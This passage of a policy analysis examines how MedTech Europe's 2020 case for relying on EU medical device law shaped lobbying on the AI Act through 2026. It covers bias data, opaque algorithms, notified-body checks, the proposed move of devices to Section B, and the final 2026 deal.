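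There is little direct evidence on products sold in the EU. *A decade of review in global regulation and research*, which covers 2015 to 2025, reports that only 3.6 per cent of AI devices approved in the United States came with data on racial composition. The US approval system is different, so the figure is only a guide to what to look for in Europe. Semedo and colleagues found that there were also no accepted standards for data quality and bias.

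Researchers could test whether the general duty of safety is enough in practice by running several CE-marked programs on the same photographs, from patients of known age, sex and ethnicity, and comparing the cases each program misses. They would also need to know whether the notified bodies had asked for such comparisons. Large differences that no assessor had noticed would show that the general duty is not enough.

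### Opaque systems

MedTech Europe argued that usability testing and clinical evaluation limit the risk from black box devices, whose decisions nobody can explain. COCIR confirmed that device law requires nothing more. The MDR and IVDR allow manufacturers to sell such devices if they are safe and perform as they should.

EIT Health largely supported this approach. Data scientists in its group insisted that opening the black box was neither possible nor useful. The group wanted explanations of how an algorithm contributes to a decision, adapted to the technical staff, doctors and patients who need them. It thought regulators should concentrate on whether a system is safe and suitable for its task when certifying it.

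Tests reveal only the faults they are designed to find. If most of the severe cases in a program's training data came from one hospital with an unusual camera, the program might learn to recognise that camera's images instead of the disease. It would then do well on new photographs from that hospital and badly elsewhere. Usability testing would not expose the fault, because staff could still operate the program and understand its recommendations. A clinical evaluation would expose it only if the manufacturer included other hospitals and cameras. An explanation showing which parts of the image influenced the result might reveal the problem sooner.

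COCIR accepted that the output of some devices needs explaining. Its example was a program that predicts delirium, a state of acute confusion, in hospital patients before the symptoms are obvious. Doctors may be unable to act on a warning alone, because delirium can take many forms, which are often contradictory. In COCIR's view, the MDR then requires enough explanation for safe and effective use. An explanation may matter less in retinal screening when a patient is referred to an eye doctor, because the patient will be examined again anyway. It could matter more when the program finds nothing and a doctor suspects it is wrong.

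Data protection law adds only a little to device law. The GDPR requires organisations that process personal data to provide meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions, but COCIR considered the wording too ambiguous to give patients a right to an explanation of their own result.

Experiments could test whether explanations make medical AI safer. Researchers could show doctors a program's recommendations, some of them wrong, and give explanations to only half of the doctors. If both groups caught the same number of errors, MedTech Europe's reliance on testing would look sound for that product.

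Prescrire raised a different concern about opacity, writing that a lack of information about data quality and clinical evaluations exposes doctors and patients to risk. It called for independent scientific assessment. The critics have the stronger case here, because MedTech Europe offered the clinical evaluation as a substitute for understanding the algorithm, but outsiders generally cannot read that evaluation. A clinic that buys one of the seven eye products for which Ong and colleagues found no published study has neither an explanation of the program nor public evidence that it works, so it must rely on the manufacturer and, where one was involved, the notified body.

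### Checks before sale

MedTech Europe wrote in 2020 that all software with an intended medical purpose "will have already gone through a rigorous certification system" before reaching the EU market. This overstated how strict certification was at the time, because the MDR did not yet apply and products on sale had met the older, less demanding directives. The association acknowledged elsewhere in the paper that some of the rules were still to come, referring to the "current (and upcoming)" frameworks.

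Some medical software also undergoes no outside check, because manufacturers certify class I programs themselves. Ong and colleagues found ten eye products in that class. Rule 11 should leave little software in class I, so MedTech Europe's statement is more accurate as a forecast than as a description of the present. Its accuracy depends on how quickly manufacturers reclassify or withdraw the older products.

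Even in the higher classes, a notified body does not necessarily examine every product before sale. It reviews the technical documentation of each class III device, but for most class IIa and IIb devices it audits the manufacturer's quality management system and reads the documentation of a representative sample. Annex VII requires it to sample all the devices under a certificate while the certificate is valid, which can be up to five years. A company whose only product is a retinal screening program will have its file read at the start, but a large manufacturer with many similar devices could sell one for some time before an assessor reads that device's file. Notified bodies must, however, consider how novel the technology is when they choose the sample.

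Prescrire objected to the notified bodies themselves, which it thought had potential conflicts of interest. Manufacturers choose which notified body assesses them and pay it fees under a contract, which gives it an incentive to be lenient. The MDR reduces this incentive but doesn't remove it. Notified bodies may not advertise their assessments as quicker, easier or less stringent than their competitors', and a lead auditor should not normally audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. Notified bodies must also audit manufacturers at least once a year, and make an unannounced visit at least once every five years.

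EIT Health complained instead that certification was expensive and slow, with changes to existing certificates taking years when self-learning software needed decisions within months. It also mentioned claims that notified bodies lacked skills. This criticism does not contradict Prescrire's, because a procedure can be slow and expensive without being rigorous.

The checks may also fail to measure whether a device improves health. The European Patients' Forum feared that AI might become so good at finding anomalies in medical images that it would lead to unnecessary diagnoses and treatment. A program that finds more tiny abnormalities may score well on a detection test without improving anyone's health. MedTech Europe said that manufacturers must prove a clinical benefit, but because the evaluations are confidential, outsiders cannot tell how strictly notified bodies apply this requirement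 to AI.

To find out how rigorous the system is, researchers would need the assessment reports and data on serious incidents and corrections for each risk class. They could also test self-certified retinal programs and those assessed by a notified body on the same photographs. If the assessed programs were no more accurate and had no better safety record, it would be hard to argue that certification provides the protection MedTech Europe attributed to it.

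## How the 2020 argument shaped the lobbying on the AI Act

The AI Act that the Commission proposed in April 2021 covered medical devices. Over the next three years, MedTech Europe concentrated on making the new law fit the MDR and IVDR. By spring 2026 it was again asking for something close to the exclusion it had requested in 2020. The Commission and the European Parliament had supported such a change, but the Council, which represents member state governments, refused it.

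### How the AI Act treats devices

The AI Act imposes its most extensive duties on high-risk AI. Under Article 6(1), AI is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale.

Section A of the AI Act's Annex I includes the MDR and IVDR, and the high-risk duties apply directly to AI covered by these laws. Section B includes the laws on cars, trains and aircraft. Very little of the Act applies directly to those products, and the Commission is supposed to bring the Act's requirements into the sectoral rules over time.

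The risk class of medical software under device law therefore usually determines whether it is high-risk under the AI Act. The Medical Device Coordination Group and the AI Board, the member states' committee for the AI Act, confirmed this in guidance published in June 2025. Software in class IIa or above is high-risk because it needs a notified body, while software that its maker certifies alone is not. Of the eye products that Ong and colleagues reviewed, the 24 in classes IIa and IIb would count as high-risk and the ten in class I would not. This is the mismatch between the two laws' classifications that MedTech Europe had feared in 2020. According to the guidance, high-risk status under the AI Act does not raise a product's class under device law.

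The manufacturer of a high-risk device has duties on risk management, data, documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Under Article 43(3), the manufacturer follows the procedure in device law, and the notified body checks the AI Act's requirements at the same time, so no second assessment is needed. For a program that analyzes retinal photographs, the notified body would examine the clinical evaluation as before, and also how the manufacturer had checked the training photographs for bias and how clinic staff could override a result.

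The Act also lets systems that keep learning change without a new assessment, provided the manufacturer planned the changes in advance and described them in the documentation for the first assessment. COCIR had proposed much the same rule for the MDR with its algorithm change protocol.

### From exclusion to alignment

MedTech Europe (2021) replied to the Commission's proposal in August of that year. It objected that the broad definition of AI would make nearly all medical device software high-risk, since most of it needs assessment by a notified body. It had already asked for a narrow high-risk category in 2020. It also described the new duties as "thematically similar" to those in device law but different in detail. It feared that manufacturers would need two notified bodies and two sets of technical documents, though it acknowledged that the Commission did not intend this.

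In the summary of its reply, MedTech Europe asks the EU to remove such misalignments and does not mention an exclusion. It also welcomes a provision that would let developers use sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. Device law had no such provision, and MedTech Europe had left bias out of its list of risks a year earlier.

MedTech Europe's tone had softened further by December 2022, when its *Key messages on the proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules* said that sound horizontal regulation could be an opportunity for innovation. The association still complained about the two ways of classifying risk and about separate systems of supervision. Its new concern was that human oversight "must not become undue human interference", because too much intervention could make some devices malfunction. This was closer to COCIR's cautious view than to MedTech Europe's own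 insistence on human oversight in 2019.

A wider group of healthcare organisations took up several of these points in June 2023, as Parliament, Council and Commission were about to negotiate the final text. The *Stakeholder joint statement on access to innovative healthcare* (2023), from representatives of manufacturers, health professionals and patients, warned of "two-track systems", with one procedure for the AI in a device and another for the rest of the device. It also called a requirement for complete and error-free data impracticable, because real medical data often has gaps, and opposed an absolute requirement for a stop button.

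The group supported Parliament's proposal to treat a high-risk duty as fulfilled where sectoral law already addressed it. Under this compromise, the AI Act would still cover devices, but their makers would not have to meet the same requirement twice. Support from patients and professionals gives the case for alignment more weight than manufacturers could give it alone, but the statement did not call for devices to be excluded from the Act.

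MedTech Europe responded to the final text with its *Medical technology industry perspective on the final AI Act* on 13 March 2024, the day Parliament approved the Act. It praised the changes lawmakers had made on data and human oversight. On implementation, it asked that the authorities that supervise notified bodies under device law also do so under the AI Act. It also asked for a single set of technical documents and for AI standards that matched those for medical devices.

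MedTech Europe still requested one exemption, for devices in clinical studies. The AI Act did not specifically mention these studies, which manufacturers need to obtain a CE marking. The association feared that a device might need a CE marking under the Act before anyone could test it on patients, which would make it impossible to collect the evidence for the marking.

MedTech Europe had preferred guidance to a new law in 2020, and in 2024 it asked for guidance on how to comply with the AI Act. Non-binding guidance issued in June 2025 met part of this request by explaining how manufacturers could combine their documents and quality management for the AI Act and EU medical device law.

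### The proposal to move devices to Section B

The AI Act's high-risk duties were due to apply to devices from 2 August 2027, according to *AI Omnibus and MDR Revision* (2026), a paper from the German medical technology association BVMed. Standards and notified bodies for the Act were not ready. In October 2025, BVMed's *Simplification* had called for at least 24 more months.

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the duties for AI in products, which would then start no later than 2 August 2028. The proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law. MedTech Europe's *Europe's health innovation needs true digital simplification* (2025), published the next day, asked for 2 August 2029 instead. It also asked for coherence with the MDR and IVDR and a clearer definition of "substantial modification", the kind of change that requires a new assessment.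 It did not ask for devices to be moved out of Section A.

Less than a month later, the Commission went further than the statement had. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), a plan of 16 December to revise both device regulations, would have moved them to Section B. The law firm Simmons & Simmons explained in *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* that the high-risk duties would no longer apply to devices unless the Commission reintroduced them through further legal acts, and that no draft of such acts existed. Another firm, Gleiss Lutz, noted that the Commission would have to take the AI Act's requirements into account when it adopted acts under the MDR. That is weaker than a duty to adopt such acts. Until the Commission acted, the result would have been very close to the exclusion MedTech Europe had requested in 2020.

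The same proposal would relax device law. Some software would move to a lower risk class. For class IIa and IIb devices, notified bodies would review the documentation of one representative product, which could stand for a manufacturer's whole portfolio. They would no longer systematically check further samples while the certificate was valid, and they could audit a manufacturer every two years if there were no safety problems. MedTech Europe based its 2020 argument on the strictness of device law, so these changes would weaken the case for relying on that law alone.

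Other parts of the proposal would strengthen the MDR. They would add an explicit mention of cybersecurity to the safety requirements and let manufacturers and notified bodies agree in advance on a plan for changes to a product. The European Commission estimated that the whole revision would save more than €3 billion a year. The Commission considered an impact assessment neither necessary nor appropriate, and presented its evidence in a staff paper instead.

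Parliament backed the move to Section B by a large majority on 26 March 2026, Medical Device Network reported. An expert quoted in the article welcomed the idea but expected a "disorderly transition" before any benefits appeared.

In April, MedTech Europe's digital health director defended Parliament's position in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* (Olbrechts, 2026), arguing that notified bodies should assess the risks of AI together with the rest of the device, because a patient's safety depends on both. For example, a maker of software that detects cancer in tissue samples already has to prove the software's clinical validity and monitor it after sale. Olbrechts wanted the AI Act's requirements on data, transparency, human oversight and logging written into Annex I of the MDR and IVDR, with clear dates. This would also prevent the period that critics feared, in which neither set of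 AI rules clearly applied.

In 2020, MedTech Europe had held that existing law sufficiently covered the risks of medical AI. Its director now wanted AI-specific requirements added to that law, which was a substantial change. The dispute had narrowed to which law should contain the requirements and who should check compliance. Olbrechts also acknowledged that not all notified bodies had the expertise to assess AI.

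MedTech Europe did not hold this position consistently. Its *AI Act deal lands* (May 2026) states that adding AI Act obligations to the MDR and IVDR "does not raise the bar". If that were true, there would be little reason to add them.

### What the EU decided in 2026

The negotiators failed to agree on 28 April but reached a deal on the night of 6 to 7 May. The deal moved machinery to Section B and kept medical devices in Section A. According to MedTech Europe, the exemption for industrial AI followed sustained pressure from Germany, while the Council's view prevailed on devices. The final text is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026.

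The regulation postpones the high-risk duties for AI in products to 2 August 2028. MedTech Europe (2026) counted this as one of its key recommendations and described it as a delay from August 2026. But the duties for devices had been due to apply in August 2027, so manufacturers gained one year. The new date is a year earlier than the association had requested.

Many products will have longer to comply. If a manufacturer sells at least one unit of a model before the duties begin, it can keep selling that model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. A retinal program launched in July 2028 could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules for years. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

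The EU also narrowed the definition of a safety component. AI that only improves convenience or efficiency no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. This could help a manufacturer whose scanner uses AI to schedule its maintenance. The change does little for diagnostic software, which is usually a medical device in its own right and can therefore be high-risk without being a safety component.

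A new Article 2(13) matters more for the 2020 dispute. It requires the Commission to adopt acts by 2 August 2027 specifying where it will limit individual duties because a law in Section A provides equivalent or better protection. The limits may not reduce the overall level of protection, and Parliament or the Council can block them. The Commission will have to compare the AI Act with device law duty by duty, which resembles the check for gaps that MedTech Europe requested in 2020. The association has a good chance of showing equivalence on risk management, where the MDR already has detailed rules, but will find this harder on training data and bias.

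The European Parliament and Council did not accept that the AI Act and product law duplicate each other. They wrote that the Act complements product law by addressing risks specific to AI, including bias, unpredictable behaviour and lack of transparency. But they accepted that complying with both could be burdensome, and told the Commission to publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how companies can combine the procedures.

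Notified bodies can apply once for designation under both the AI Act and device law where device law provides for a joint procedure. Those already designated under device law must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, but may assess high-risk AI in the meantime if they meet conditions on independence and expertise. Manufacturers may test high-risk devices in real-world conditions before selling them, which partly resolves the association's concern about clinical studies.

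### The health committee and the testing bodies

The dispute continued after the deal because the revision of the MDR and IVDR was still under negotiation. MedTech Europe immediately called the revision the "critical vehicle" for its remaining demands and asked lawmakers to put the high-risk requirements into device law without a duplicate conformity assessment.

TÜV-Verband, the German association of technical testing organisations, opposed an exemption. In a September 2026 press release, *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*, timed for a meeting of EU health ministers, it warned that the MDR reform could remove devices from the AI Act almost unnoticed.

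Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* reports that Parliament's health committee adopted its position on the reform on 3 December 2026. On the same day, TÜV-Verband accused the committee of missing a chance to improve patient safety and warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent tests could create new risks for patients. The criticism suggests that the committee supported some kind of exemption, but does not establish what it adopted on AI. Parliament and the Council must still agree on a text, so the law has not changed and devices remain in Section A for now.

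TÜV-Verband's members have a financial interest in the outcome. They include notified bodies such as TÜV SÜD, which would earn less if there were fewer tests. The interest is less direct for the AI Act because notified bodies would still assess devices in Section B, although they would have more work if there were more requirements to check.

The association's concern about the two changes together is nevertheless reasonable. If the revision moved a retinal program from class IIa to class I, the manufacturer would no longer need a notified body, so the program would no longer meet the second condition of Article 6(1). The program would then be subject to neither an outside check nor the high-risk requirements, even if the MDR stayed in Section A.

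Olbrechts's proposal could avoid part of this problem. Annex I of the MDR applies to devices in every class, so AI requirements written there could also bind the makers of class I software. Protection would depend on how completely the Commission copied the requirements, and on whether manufacturers who certify their own products followed them.

The EU's treatment of machinery is a possible model for medical devices. The Commission must write AI requirements into the machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028, when the high-risk duties would otherwise have begun. A similar obligation for devices would address much of the criticism of Section B. The Commission's December 2025 proposal would have given it the power to add such requirements, but with no deadline.

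### Evidence of influence

MedTech Europe's central argument changed little between 2020 and 2026, but this does not prove that the argument influenced the law. The association certainly had access to policymakers. Together with COCIR and DIGITALEUROPE, it lobbied Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and the member states' ambassadors to the EU. The other two associations wanted the same outcome, and BVMed also argued that device law should take precedence. Even where the EU did what MedTech Europe had asked, there are other plausible explanations.

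| Request in 2020 | Position in December 2026 | Other explanations for the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude devices from an AI law | Refused, though the Commission may limit individual duties | The Council opposed the move to Section B; Parliament had favoured a similar way of limiting duties in 2023 |
| Define high risk narrowly | Partly met through the new definition of a safety component | The change applies to all products in Annex I |
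| Keep supervision with device bodies | Largely met, but notified bodies need a further designation | The White Paper had already planned to use existing procedures and authorities |
| Prefer guidance to new law | Guidance exists alongside a binding law | Late standards left companies in many sectors needing advice |

The best evidence of influence would be the Commission's proposal to move devices to Section B, because it came so soon after the Commission had left them in Section A. But the Commission was under pressure from several sources. Parliament had called for a revision of the MDR in October 2024, and in November nine governments, including those of France and Germany, had set out reforms they wanted. Companies and business associations submitted about 61 per cent of the 427 responses to the Commission's call for evidence on the revision. Some respondents wanted device law to be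 more consistent with EU legislation on AI.

The outcome of the Omnibus negotiations suggests that the medical technology industry's influence had limits. *Euro Roundup EU lawmakers reach agreement on critical medicines act*, a report from RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, described the deal as a defeat for the industry's efforts to win an exemption. Medical technology and machinery makers had both argued that two laws meant duplicate work, but only machinery makers obtained the exemption, with Germany's support. In *AI omnibus* (2026), the digital industry association DIGITALEUROPE celebrated the result for machinery and complained that medical technology had been left behind. It estimated that the change would save a typical small manufacturer up to €600,000 in the first year.

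To show that MedTech Europe itself made a difference, researchers would need records of its meetings with officials, successive drafts of the proposals, or amendments that reproduced its wording. They would also have to show that officials had not taken the same ideas from COCIR, BVMed or a national government.
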